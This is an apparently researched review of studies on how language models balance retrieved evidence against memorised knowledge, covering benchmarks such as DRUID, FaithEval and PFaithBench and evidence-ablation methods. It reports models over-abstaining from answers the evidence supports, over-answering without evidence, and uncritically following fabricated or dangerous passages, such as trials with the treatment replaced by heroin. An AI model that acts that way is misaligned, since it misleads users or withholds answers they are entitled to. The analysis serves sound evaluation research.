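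Hagström and colleagues conclude that synthetic data exaggerate repulsion and that repulsion is rare with real text. Augenstein (2026) repeats this conclusion in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, a published keynote by one of the DRUID paper's authors. The conclusion fits Llama's averages, which are positive for every stance in DRUID, but fits Pythia's less well. Pythia's average in DRUID was 0.03 for refuting evidence and −0.26 for passages that only lean towards refuting the claim. When Pythia was given refuting passages, the number of claims it called true rose from 445 to 543. Llama's results also varied widely. Supporting passages in DRUID changed its probability for "true" by an average of 0.04 on the rescaled measure, with a standard deviation of 0.39, so many of them must have lowered it.

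### How the answers changed

The researchers also counted each model's most likely answers, and the counts give a rather different picture of Llama on DRUID:

| Stance of the evidence | "False", without → with | "None", without → with | "True", without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutes (1,760 pairs) | 1,614 → 1,528 | 21 → 202 | 125 → 30 |
| Supports (909 pairs) | 528 → 124 | 11 → 285 | 370 → 500 |
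| Insufficient (2,045 pairs) | 1,726 → 600 | 27 → 1,226 | 292 → 219 |

The last row appears to leave out the 685 insufficient passages that lean towards support.

Llama's highest ACU score on DRUID was for refuting evidence, yet that evidence reduced the number of "false" answers by 86. Llama had already called most of these claims false, so its answers had little room to improve, and some passages led it to answer "none" instead. Its probability for "true", which was usually low already, fell by an average of 71% of its value. ACU gives full credit for that fall even when the top answer, and therefore the count of answers, stays the same.

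When given the evidence, Llama's answer matched the stance of 87% of the refuting passages, 60% of the insufficient ones and 55% of the supporting ones. These percentages are easier to interpret than the ACU scores and show a clear weakness with supporting evidence. When Llama missed, it answered "none" more often than "false".

The counts also show that Llama dropped its prior answer in at least 499 of its 653 conflicts, or 76%. In 125 of the conflicts, it had answered "true" and the passage refuted the claim. With evidence, Llama answered "true" to only 30 of all the claims with refuting passages, so it dropped at least 95 of those 125 answers. In the other 528, it had answered "false" and the passage supported the claim. By the same reasoning, it dropped at least 404 of those answers. Many of the dropped answers became "none", meaning Llama gave up its prior answer without adopting the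 one the evidence supported.

### Which passages the models use

To find out what makes a passage effective, Hagström and colleagues measured how strongly its properties correlate with ACU. They used Spearman correlations, which compare rankings, and treated supporting and refuting evidence separately. The properties included length, reading difficulty, perplexity, hedging words, references to other sources and the number of words shared with the claim.

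On DRUID, no single property of the text correlated strongly with how far a passage moved the model. In ConflictQA, the number of shared words mattered most for supporting passages. Augenstein states more generally in a keynote that models favour passages similar to the query. That may be true of the synthetic results and earlier work by other researchers, but the DRUID results don't support it.

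References to outside sources, such as a study or a news report, mostly made little difference to Llama and Pythia either, though a human reader might give more weight to a passage that has them. Earlier work on synthetic passages had also found little effect.

The source of a passage mattered more. Both models followed refuting evidence more closely when it came from a fact-checking site. The pattern was similar for passages published after the claim and for the original fact-checker's summary, but these groups overlap heavily. The researchers suggest this is because fact-checkers write assertively, address the claim directly and offer several arguments. That is plausible, but their list of hedging words, which should capture some of the difference in assertiveness, had little correlation with ACU. The models may simply recognise a page's stance more easily when the page states its verdict.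 If so, the result doesn't show that they treat fact-checkers as more trustworthy.

Llama was also less faithful to long refuting passages than to short ones in both DRUID and ConflictQA. CounterFact showed no such effect, but its evidence is always a single short sentence, so an effect of length would be hard to detect there. Length may also be a proxy for something else, such as how much of the passage is about the claim.

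These properties may still matter despite their weak correlations. The researchers first asked people to label some of them, but the annotators disagreed so often that the researchers switched to automatic measures. A word list, for example, can miss a hedge, and an imprecise measure makes a real relationship look weaker. Properties may also work in combination, which is the researchers' preferred explanation for the effect of fact-checking pages. They acknowledge that correlations alone can't show what causes a model to use a passage.

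The kind of fact may matter too. Augenstein describes DynamicQA, a dataset her group released in 2024 to compare facts that never change with facts that change over time or depend on one's point of view. Altered passages shifted models' output more when they concerned unchanging facts than changing ones, which is the opposite of what a user would want. A fact's changeability predicted the size of this shift better than its popularity did. Because DynamicQA measures the shift in the model's whole output, its results are not directly comparable with ACU.

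### How much the prompt matters

All the scores so far come from prompts that the researchers tuned by hand. They tried about 21 prompts, with zero, two or three worked examples, on 390 samples from DRUID. For prompts without evidence, they looked for the one whose answers best matched the fact-checkers' verdicts, and for prompts with evidence, the one whose answers best matched the stance labels. The best prompts for both models had three examples: a true claim about the US national debt, a false one about the coronavirus (or, in Pythia's prompt without evidence, about 5G and cancer), and an unanswerable one about a single by the band Blackpink.

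The researchers also ran a plain "zero-shot" prompt, which has no examples. The average scores changed considerably:

| | Llama, three examples | Llama, no examples | Pythia, three examples | Pythia, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 0.74 | 0.57 | −0.05 | 0.32 |
| ConflictQA | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| DRUID | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Llama's DRUID score fell from 0.84 with the tuned prompt to 0.34 with the plain one, which also reversed the comparison between datasets. Llama used the evidence in DRUID more than in the two synthetic datasets with the tuned prompt, but less with the plain one. The researchers tuned the prompts only on DRUID, which could easily have given it an advantage. They say in their abstract that synthetic data inflate context use. For Llama's overall average, this is true only with the plain prompt, although it is also true for supporting evidence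 with the tuned prompt.

The difference between the models shrinks as well. On DRUID, Llama led Pythia by 0.59 with the tuned prompts but by only 0.19 with the plain prompt, which is worded the same for both models. Llama scored higher on every dataset, so the finding that it follows evidence more closely still holds, but the size of its lead depends mostly on the prompt.

The correlations with text properties were more stable. The researchers report that they were largely the same under both prompts.

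The examples may not fully explain Llama's higher score, because its tuned prompt also switches to a question about the passage's stance when there is evidence. The plain prompt keeps the question of whether the claim is true or false, based on the evidence provided. Pythia's DRUID score rose by only 0.10 with a tuned prompt that also kept the true-or-false question. This hints that the change of question was important for Llama, but no one ran Llama with the three examples and the original question, so the two effects can't be separated.

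Prompt wording has a large effect on newer models too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions such as who directed the film *Supercock*. Each prompt included a sentence with a wrong answer, here David Nutter instead of Gus Trikonis. When the prompt told the models to answer only from the document, they gave the wrong answer nearly every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, they gave the wrong answer between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

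Smaller changes also had an effect. With the sentence placed directly before the question, Claude followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. The rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the model's own answer came first and the user then said that a new source disagreed. This version changes two things at once, because it both commits the model to an answer and warns it of a disagreement. Jeripity Venkata used single sentences, which are closer to CounterFact than to the web pages in DRUID, but the results make it unlikely that only small, older models are sensitive to wording.

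### What the score measures

With the plain prompt, ACU compares two answers to nearly the same question, so it is a reasonable measure of how far evidence moves a model's judgement of a claim. However, the phrase "based on the provided evidence" doesn't specify whether the model should also use what it learned in training.

With Llama's tuned prompt, ACU subtracts the model's judgement of whether a claim is true from its judgement of whether a passage supports the claim. If a model gives a claim a 0.95 probability of being false and then correctly reports that a passage supports it, the model gets a high score even if the passage hasn't changed that probability.

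The answer "none" also changes meaning. In the prompt without evidence, it means the model is unsure or can't answer. In the tuned prompt with evidence, it means the passage doesn't contain enough information. A model can have learned that a claim is false and still be right to answer "none" when the passage is vague.

The tuned score isn't a clean measure of reading ability either, because it depends on where the model started. If the same model, which gave "false" a probability of 0.95 before seeing any evidence, reads a refuting passage and gives a probability of 0.95 that it refutes the claim, its score is about 0 because the probability hasn't changed. A model that started with no leaning either way would get a high score for the same reading. *CUB* (2025), the group's later benchmark, reports a similar problem with a related score, on which some fine-tuned models did badly, perhaps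 because they were already more confident without the evidence and had less room to improve.

Llama's score of 0.34 on DRUID is therefore a better measure than its 0.84 of whether evidence changes the model's judgment of a claim. The share of stances Llama identified correctly is a better measure than either score of whether it can tell what a passage says. A test could measure the two separately by asking whether the claim is true, both with and without the passage, and asking about the passage's stance in a separate question.

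## Taking the evidence away to see whether the answer depended on it

When a model gives the same answer with and without a passage, the passage may have agreed with what the model learned in training, or the model may have ignored it. Contradictory evidence can distinguish between these explanations, but most of the passages in DRUID didn't contradict the models' prior answers. To study such cases, researchers remove evidence and check whether the answer changes.

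### Judging the claim alone

The simplest test is to give a model the claim without any evidence. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had five open models label claims as supported or refuted, first with no evidence and then with the evidence that each dataset's annotators chose. The claims came from three datasets. Those in HOVER combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, those in FEVEROUS can depend on tables as well as text, and those in Climate-FEVER are about climate change.

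| Accuracy, claim alone → with evidence | HOVER | FEVEROUS | Climate-FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.72 → 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.75 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.61 → 0.63 | 0.61 → 0.81 | 0.79 → 0.83 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.64 → 0.65 | 0.64 → 0.82 | 0.82 → 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 → 0.63 | 0.62 → 0.82 | 0.83 → 0.84 |

On Climate-FEVER, Llama 3.1 70B did almost as well without evidence as with it, so we can learn very little from its 84% accuracy about whether it used the evidence. But the small gain doesn't show that it ignored the evidence either. Qwen3 32B gained just as little on HOVER, where it had plenty of room to improve, probably because it struggled to combine the facts. A model can gain little from evidence because it already knows the answer or because it can't use what it reads.

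Some of the claim-only accuracy also comes from guessing. The published recall figures imply that about 72% of the Climate-FEVER claims share one label, so a model that always gave that label would match Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy of 0.72. Llama did more than repeat one label, since its macro-F1, which averages performance over the two labels, was 0.71, and a constant answer would get about 0.42. Still, the models could not abstain. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, gave Llama 3.1 8B that option on 500 real claims from AVeriTeC, again with no evidence, and it answered "not enough evidence" for 235 of them.

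Claim-only tests also check whether a model saw a benchmark's facts in training. *ClaimDB* (2026), a set of claims about large databases, includes such a test of GPT-5-mini and reports no sign of contamination.

Bernardelle and colleagues also surrounded the evidence with irrelevant text from Wikipedia's article on llamas. With the evidence four-fifths of the way through a prompt of 16,384 tokens, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on Climate-FEVER was 0.33, compared with 0.75 with the claim alone. Irrelevant text can evidently change a verdict too, which complicates every test that changes the amount of text. A verdict that changes when text is removed may not have depended on the content of that text.

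### Deleting what the model cites

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, remove evidence more selectively. Their method, Fact-Ablated Evaluation, deletes only the sentences that the model itself cites:

1. The model reads a claim and a set of numbered sentences, then gives a verdict and cites the sentences behind it. This is round 0.
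2. The researchers delete the cited sentences, and the model judges the claim again from what remains. This is round 1.
3. They delete whatever the model cited this time and repeat the process until round 4.

In one example, a Llama model judged the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London. After the researchers deleted the sentence that established this, the model kept its verdict and cited a different sentence, which didn't support it. It should have answered "not enough information".

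The researchers use only claims that the full evidence supports or refutes. They call the share of verdicts that match the original label in round r the accuracy, a_r. Accuracy should therefore collapse once the evidence is gone. Dividing by the starting accuracy gives the share retained, g_r = a_r / a₀, and there are three scores:

- Immediate sensitivity, IS = 1 − g₁, is the share of the starting accuracy lost after the first deletion.
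- End-state retention, ER = 1 − g_R, is the share lost by the final round, R, which here is round 4. Despite its name, a high score means that the model retained little.
- Ideal offset, IO = 1 − (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_R) / R, is 1 minus the average accuracy after the deletions.

Higher is better for all three. Two invented models show how they work:

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | IS | ER | IO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
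| Model A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Both models lose half their accuracy immediately and 90% by the end. Model B gets the better ideal offset only because it started with lower accuracy and this score doesn't divide by a₀. The same thing happened in the real Climate-FEVER results. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite started at 49% accuracy and GPT-4o-mini at 65%. Gemini kept slightly more of its starting accuracy over the four rounds, 12% against 11%, yet it has the higher ideal offset. The other two scores are safer for comparing models.

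### Scores for off-the-shelf models

Deng and colleagues tested four models, all released in 2024 or 2025, on FEVER and three specialised datasets. SciFact and Check-COVID pair scientific and COVID-19 claims with research sources. Each cell gives IS / ER / IO as percentages:

| | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55 / 78 / 71 | 63 / 99 / 87 | 75 / 97 / 93 | 66 / 97 / 86 |
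| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 75 / 98 / 91 | 76 / 98 / 92 | 74 / 97 / 94 | 71 / 96 / 89 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67 / 95 / 85 | 74 / 100 / 92 | 80 / 100 / 96 | 69 / 100 / 89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 / 68 / 63 | 48 / 93 / 76 | 37 / 73 / 71 | 45 / 93 / 74 |

Llama gave the right verdict on 83 of every 100 FEVER claims before any deletion, 47 after the first deletion and 27 after the fourth. Gemini's count fell from 81 to 20 to 1 at the same points. Little of this decline came from models switching to the opposite verdict, which happened at most 3% of the time for any model and dataset.

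Deng and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. Their scores support this for Llama at most. The other three models lost more than half their accuracy after the first deletion on every dataset, and after the fourth they had lost at least 95% of it in every case except GPT-4o-mini on FEVER.

Being able to answer from memory also doesn't necessarily make a model less sensitive to evidence. Climate-FEVER was the easiest of Bernardelle and colleagues' datasets to judge from memory. Llama's immediate sensitivity was lowest on that dataset, but GPT-4o-mini and Qwen were most sensitive there.

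The widest gap between accuracy and sensitivity came from ordinary fine-tuning. A Llama model that the researchers had trained on FEVER claims with their evidence reached 96% accuracy, but its immediate sensitivity was only 11%. This looks like heavy reliance on memory. However, they had left out every claim labelled "not enough information", so the model may simply have learned never to give that answer. (REAL, their own training method, adds examples with the evidence removed.)

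### When an unchanged verdict is justified

A model should keep its verdict after a deletion if the remaining text still supports it. On FEVER, the four models cited between 65% and 70% of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so roughly a third of that evidence was still there after the first deletion. The remaining text may also have contained unmarked evidence, because FEVER's annotators looked only for enough evidence to settle a claim. Models also sometimes cited sentence numbers that didn't exist, and deleting those removes nothing. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that redundant evidence makes it hard to tell whether a model read the answer in the text or recalled it.

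Leftover evidence affects immediate sensitivity most, since later rounds remove more of it. It can't easily explain the whole difference between models. Llama and Gemini started with the same sentences and cited similar shares of the marked evidence, but after four rounds Llama still gave the right verdict on 27 of every 100 claims, compared with 1 for Gemini.

In an earlier experiment, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022), in *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, deleted phrases or whole sentences from the evidence for claims in FEVER, HOVER and VitaminC. Many such deletions leave sufficient evidence. For the claim that Efraim Diveroli went to federal prison, the evidence that he was sentenced to "four years in federal prison" is still enough without the word "four". The researchers selected 1,000 cases in which three older models (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT) all kept their verdict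 after the deletion. Annotators, told to ignore their own knowledge, found the remaining evidence sufficient in 570 of them. Where a whole sentence had been deleted from FEVER evidence, the rest was sufficient in 81 of 200 cases.

So for those models, an unchanged verdict was justified more than half the time. That proportion doesn't carry over to Fact-Ablated Evaluation, which deletes different text and tests newer models, but it shows why someone has to check the remaining text. Even passages selected to be insufficient need checking. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) reports a human audit of 250 such passages for SciFact claims, which found that 10.8% settled the claim, were ambiguous or were otherwise invalid.

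Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory inside the models. They recorded a model's internal state just before it answered. On three of the four datasets, deleting evidence moved this state towards the one produced by the claim alone. This fits their explanation but supports it only weakly, because deleting evidence makes the prompt more like the claim alone, so some movement in that direction is likely whatever the model relies on.

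A change to "not enough information" is ambiguous too. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced how an automated fact-checker built on a 9-billion-parameter model reached its verdicts. With one search method, it wrongly gave this label to 34 claims that the evidence settled, and for 33 of them the complete evidence was in the prompt. The model itself abstained in 15 of those 33 cases, and in the other 18 it gave a verdict that the program's validation rules overturned. For one claim about Labor Day, the model correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted but entered "supported" as its verdict. The program found no supporting passage and changed the label to "not enough information". An abstention is therefore informative only if the same model would have answered correctly with the evidence present.

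### One question, two passages

Pairwise faithfulness evaluation tests each question with and without the evidence needed to answer it. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces PFaithBench, a benchmark of 3,344 questions, each with two nearly identical passages. One contains the answer, and the other lacks a key fact. For a question about when Massachusetts first required children to attend school, the sufficient passage mentions "the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852", and the insufficient one stops after "compulsory education".

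The small edit matters because models can learn to spot missing evidence by superficial signs. In Qiu and colleagues' final test, Qwen2.5 7B recognised 96% of the 54 insufficient passages. After they fine-tuned it on examples that replaced insufficient text with a fixed "no evidence" marker, it still handled the marker perfectly but recognised only 1% of the passages.

Zhang and colleagues prompt the model to use only the provided text and to answer "I don't know" if that text is insufficient. When the passage is insufficient, the answer 1852 is true but breaks the instruction. A user who only wanted the year might well prefer it to "I don't know".

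Zhang and colleagues call it over-answering when a model answers from the insufficient passage, and over-abstention when it declines to answer from the sufficient one. Their strictest score counts a pair only if the model answers correctly from the first passage and abstains on the second. These are some of the averages:

| | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Both passages handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
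| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.7% | 8.7% | 33.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 32.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, with reasoning | 17.3% | 8.6% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, without reasoning | 27.9% | 6.4% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.6 27B, with reasoning | 56.6% | 2.1% | 33.8% |

Zhang and colleagues count 39 models, but this includes 12 models counted twice, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without, so only 27 are distinct. All are open, and the newest date from April 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that 35 of the 39 entries lean towards over-answering, although their published averages show this for only 34. Reasoning had no consistent effect. It doubled over-answering for Qwen3.6 27B and nearly halved it for Qwen3.5 9B.

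Over-answering is not always recall. The researchers also measured leakage, the share of insufficient passages for which a model still gave the reference answer. Comparing leakage with the over-answering rate for each model family shows that only 15% to 41% of over-answers matched the reference. Many of the rest were presumably guesses or faulty memories. Leakage misses some recall, though, because about a quarter of the questions come with counterfactual passages. The reference answer to those questions is false, so a model that recalls the true answer is counted as wrong.

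Leftover evidence may be a problem here too, mainly for questions that need several facts. For these questions, the researchers replaced one supporting passage with an irrelevant one and kept all 1,000 pairs. For the other questions, a language model rewrote the passage, and human checkers rejected more than a fifth of the results. Over-answering was usually highest on the multi-fact questions, at 79% for Qwen3.6 27B with reasoning. This may be because a missing fact is hard to notice, but Qiu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that many supposedly multi-step questions need only one step.

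### Changing what the search finds

Bakke and Heggelund replaced part of the evidence instead of deleting it. They used HerO, a fact-checking system in which a language model writes an imaginary fact-check of the claim and the system then searches for documents that resemble it. They ran the search with imaginary fact-checks that supported the claim, refuted it or gave both sides. In every run, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the fact-checks and judged the claims.

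Bakke and Heggelund report that about half of the retrieved documents were unique to each version. More exactly, of all the documents that either search found, 42% to 56% appeared in both. If the two lists were equally long, 28% to 41% of the documents in each were unique to it, which is less than the reported half.

The verdicts changed little overall. The standard system refuted 66.8% of the 500 claims and supported 28.4%. With supportive articles, 4 percentage points moved from "refuted" to "supported", and with the other two versions no category changed by more than 0.8 points. The supportive version was also weaker than intended, because Llama refused to write at least one of the articles for 94 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19.

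Memory is unlikely to be the main reason for this stability. Without any evidence, Llama agreed with the standard system's verdicts on only 31% of claims and abstained on 47%, compared with 2.4% for the standard system. The evidence therefore made a difference, though which documents the search found mattered less. Bakke and Heggelund suggest that either the key documents appeared in every version or the different documents had similar content.

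Verdicts on individual claims can also change while the totals stay stable. In the researchers' detailed example, the four versions of the system gave three different verdicts on a false claim linking a US politician to hospice fraud. Two refuted it, one found conflicting evidence and one found too little evidence.

### Deletion compared with contradiction

Deleting the evidence can show that a model relied on its memory, even when the memory and the evidence agree. A contradiction test can't examine those cases without first changing the evidence. Deletion also avoids having to write a false passage, which a model might reject because it is implausible.

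But deleting the evidence doesn't test how a model responds to evidence that contradicts its memory. A model could choose a verdict from memory, search the text for a sentence to cite, and abstain when it finds none. It would look fully dependent on its evidence until someone gave it a passage that supported the opposite verdict. Conversely, a model that fills gaps from memory may still follow a passage that contradicts what it remembers.

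Each counterfactual question in PFaithBench comes with both a factual passage and one that contradicts common knowledge, so the two can be compared directly. When the key fact was missing, Qwen3.6 27B without reasoning abstained about equally often, 78% of the time with the factual passages and 79% with the counterfactual ones. When the fact was present, it gave the passage's answer 88% of the time with the factual passages but only 47% with the counterfactual ones. Gemma 4 31B showed the same pattern, with abstention rates of 84% and 82% and answer rates of 85% and 42%.

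## How to score a model that is right when its evidence is wrong

A model's judgment of a claim can be scored against the stance of the evidence it was given or against a fact-checker's verdict, and the choice can change which model scores higher. The first method penalizes a model for correctly rejecting a false passage, while the second allows a model to ignore every passage and still score well from memory.

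### A worked example

Suppose a test has 100 true-or-false claims, each with a passage that clearly supports or refutes it. The model's prior answer and the passage are both right on 72 claims. Only the passage is right on 18, only the prior answer is right on 8, and neither is right on 2. The model and the passage therefore conflict on 26 claims. Three invented models would score as follows:

| | Faithfulness, all claims | Correctness, all claims | Faithfulness, conflicts only | Correctness, conflicts only |
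|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the evidence | 100% | 90% | 100% | 69% |
| Always keeps its prior answer | 74% | 80% | 0% | 31% |
| Sides with whichever is right | 92% | 98% | 69% | 100% |

The model that follows whichever is right, the passage or its own memory, loses 8 faithfulness points for rejecting 8 false passages. It also gets 2 claims wrong because neither source has the right answer. Most people would call it the best of the three models, but it scores lower on faithfulness than one that always follows the passage.

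The model that never uses its evidence still scores 74% for faithfulness and 80% for correctness, because most of the passages repeat its own answer. Scoring only the cases where the passage contradicts the model's own answer removes this credit, but the faithfulness and correctness scores still rank different models first.

A model that always follows its evidence is as accurate as that evidence, here 90%. A model that always answers from memory is as accurate as its memory, here 80%. Researchers who write their own passages decide how many are false, so they also decide which of these two habits scores higher.

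### FaithEval's rule

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, ICLR 2025) is the clearest case of a test that gives credit for false answers. One of its three tasks uses about 1,000 multiple-choice questions on grade-school science from ARC-Challenge. For each question, the researchers picked a wrong option at random and had GPT-4o write several paragraphs of invented support for it. For a question about why a tree branch floats on water, the passage describes iron-like compounds in wood and early shipbuilders who used magnetized timber, and a model is marked correct if it answers that wood is magnetic.

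The researchers tested 18 models released by September 2024. With no passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly. With the false passages, the correct answer in the key was the false one, and GPT-4o gave it 47.5% of the time. The drop reflects how often GPT-4o did not give the false answer, rather than a loss of scientific knowledge. The passages were not hard to read, since people scored 95% on a sample of them.

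The ranking of the models changed a great deal:

| | Rank with no passage | Rank with a false passage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 18 | 3 |

The two rankings have a correlation of about −0.44 across all 18 models, so models with more science knowledge tended to score worse. Mistral 7B had the least knowledge and came third, perhaps because little of what it had learned conflicted with the passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did well on both, which shows that a model can have the knowledge to answer correctly and still give the passage's answer when told to.

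Ming and colleagues defend their rule mainly by arguing that ungrounded answers can erode users' trust. They add that such answers can have severe consequences in healthcare, finance and law. This argument is persuasive for a document that only the user has, such as a contract, because general knowledge can't replace the text. It is less persuasive for the claim that wood is magnetic, since few readers would trust a chatbot more for repeating it.

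They also give a diagnostic reason, for a related task with two conflicting passages. Models may have seen the original questions in training, so an altered passage helps show whether a model is using the text or a memorised answer. The same reasoning works well for the science questions, because a model that answers "magnetic" has almost certainly used the passage. But detecting that a model used its evidence doesn't show that it should have.

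### Obeying dangerous evidence

Medicine is a hard test for the view that a model should always follow its evidence. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) started with 203 clinical questions, each paired with reports of real trials. They replaced the treatment throughout with an invented word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a toxic substance. A question about a blood pressure drug could become one about heroin, but the trial results stayed the same. The models could answer that the outcome was higher, lower or no different with the treatment, or that they were uncertain.

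The nine models tested, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, mostly accepted the altered trials without question. Even with a prompt that urged scepticism, each model's rate of "uncertain" answers was at most 13 percentage points higher, on average, than with the real treatments. One response suggested that a SIM card in a trial might be "a type of flat, possibly absorbable" material. Some responses were sceptical, including one that questioned an article's reliability because it included cocaine in an HIV treatment.

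Mo and colleagues measured how often models gave the answer the trial data supported, but cautioned that a higher rate "is not necessarily better". They reported the rate of "uncertain" answers separately and did not propose a general rule for when a model should stop following its evidence.

The results are a strong objection to the rule of always obeying the evidence, which would give full marks to an answer that favoured heroin without caveats. They are a weaker criticism of the models. The questions typically begin "Given these studies", so a model could reasonably take them to be about what the studies found. The original answer to 46.3% of the questions was also "no difference", and a model that reports that a poison did no better than a placebo is not recommending the poison.

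### Scoring for truth

Scoring against a verdict key avoids rewarding a model for repeating falsehoods, but it gives full marks for correct answers reached without using the evidence. It also doesn't specify how a model should choose an answer when its memory and the passage conflict. Without access to the key, the model has to estimate which is more likely to be right.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, call this ability situated faithfulness. A model with this ability relies on its own knowledge when that seems more reliable and on the passage when the passage does. To measure it, the researchers tested each question twice, once with a correct passage and once with an incorrect one, and averaged the two accuracies:

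Situated faithfulness = (accuracy with correct passages + accuracy with incorrect passages) / 2

An incorrect passage presumably can't help a model answer a question it would otherwise get wrong. The researchers therefore treat the model's accuracy without any passage as the upper limit for the second term. In practice, accuracy can exceed this limit. On one dataset, GPT-4o mini scored 20.0% without a passage and 25.3% with incorrect passages under one of the prompts.

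Applied to the 100 invented claims, the formula gives these scores:

| | Accuracy on the 90 claims with correct passages | Accuracy on the 10 claims with incorrect passages | Situated faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the evidence | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always keeps its prior answer | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Sides with whichever is right | 100% | 80% | 90% |

The best model still comes first, but the other two have swapped places. The model that ignores the evidence trailed the one that follows it on ordinary correctness, 80% to 90%. It now leads on situated faithfulness, 80% to 50%, because the 10 incorrect passages together count as much as the 90 correct ones.

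The same weighting affects the published results. GPT-4o averaged 70.8% across six datasets with no passage and 53.9% when the researchers simply added the passage to the prompt. The 53.9% is the average of about 93% with correct passages and 15% with incorrect ones. By my calculation, adding the passages would have raised the score if more than about 72% of them had been correct.

The gap was widest on RedditQA, which pairs multiple-choice questions with real Reddit posts that contain factual errors. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 84.1% with no post to 12.5% with an incorrect one. People wrote these posts without trying to fool a model, so the weakness isn't limited to passages that another model made up.

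A model can become better at judging evidence with little loss of accuracy when the evidence is correct. In one prompt, Huang and colleagues warned the model that the passage might be wrong and put the passage after the question. This raised GPT-4o mini's average accuracy with incorrect passages from 10% to 46%, and lowered its accuracy with correct ones only from 93% to 92%. On those figures, the prompt would be worth using if up to about 95% of the passages were correct.

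A more elaborate prompt had the model compare its confidence in each answer step by step. On FreshQA, which includes questions whose answers change over time, this lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy with correct passages from 96.3% to 82.7%. This may be partly because a model can be confident about a fact that has since changed. Confidence can also be a poor guide when passages contradict each other. *Selective QA over Conflicting Multi-Source Personal Memory* (2026) notes that Chen, Zhang and Choi found that question-answering models' confidence in such cases didn't match how often they were right.

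A single average also hides which kind of error a model makes, which is why studies of persistence and correction report the two separately.

### Letting the request decide

Another approach is to score the model against the passage when the user asks for an answer from the passage alone, and against the facts when the user asks what is true. By this standard, FaithEval's answer key is right, because its prompt told models to answer "using only the information provided in the context". GPT-4o therefore failed to follow an instruction when it gave the true answer instead of the passage's. The medical questions are harder to score, because a prompt that says "Given these studies" could be asking for either answer.

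Wording affected older models too. *Context-faithful Prompting for Large Language Models* (2023) treats a model as completely faithful only if it never returns its original answer after an edit to the passage. It reports that GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generally followed the passage more when the question asked for someone's opinion. This makes sense, because a model can report an opinion accurately even if the opinion is wrong.

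A newer version of *Task Matters*, Sun and colleagues' comparison of different requests about the same facts, gives the best evidence on how the request affects a model's score. It adds detailed scores and a newer model, GPT-5.2. When Qwen2.5 14B only had to copy out the relevant sentence, it scored 78.4 with passages that agreed with its memory and 81.2 with implausible contradictions. When it had to answer a question from the passage alone, its accuracy fell from 87.4% with agreeing passages to 41.6% with implausible contradictions.

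The researchers also added explanations to the plausible contradictions, which made Qwen follow the contradictions more under both prompts. This counted as an improvement when the prompt told Qwen to use only the passage, where its accuracy rose from 70.2% to 85.5%, and as a failure when the prompt told it to use only its own beliefs, where its accuracy fell from 25.7% to 4.1%.

But models don't reliably do what the request asks. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% if the passage matched that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When told to use only the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with implausible contradictions than with passages that matched its knowledge. It therefore sometimes followed the passage when it should have used its own knowledge, and sometimes did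 the reverse. A test with only one kind of request would have missed one of these errors.

It isn't clear that switching between these two instructions changed Qwen's answers much. When the contradictions were plausible and the prompt told it to use only the passage, Qwen gave the passage's answer 70.2% of the time, so it gave its own answer at most 29.8% of the time. When told to use its own beliefs, it gave its own answer 25.7% of the time. By contrast, Jeripity Venkata found that similar instructions had large effects in newer models.

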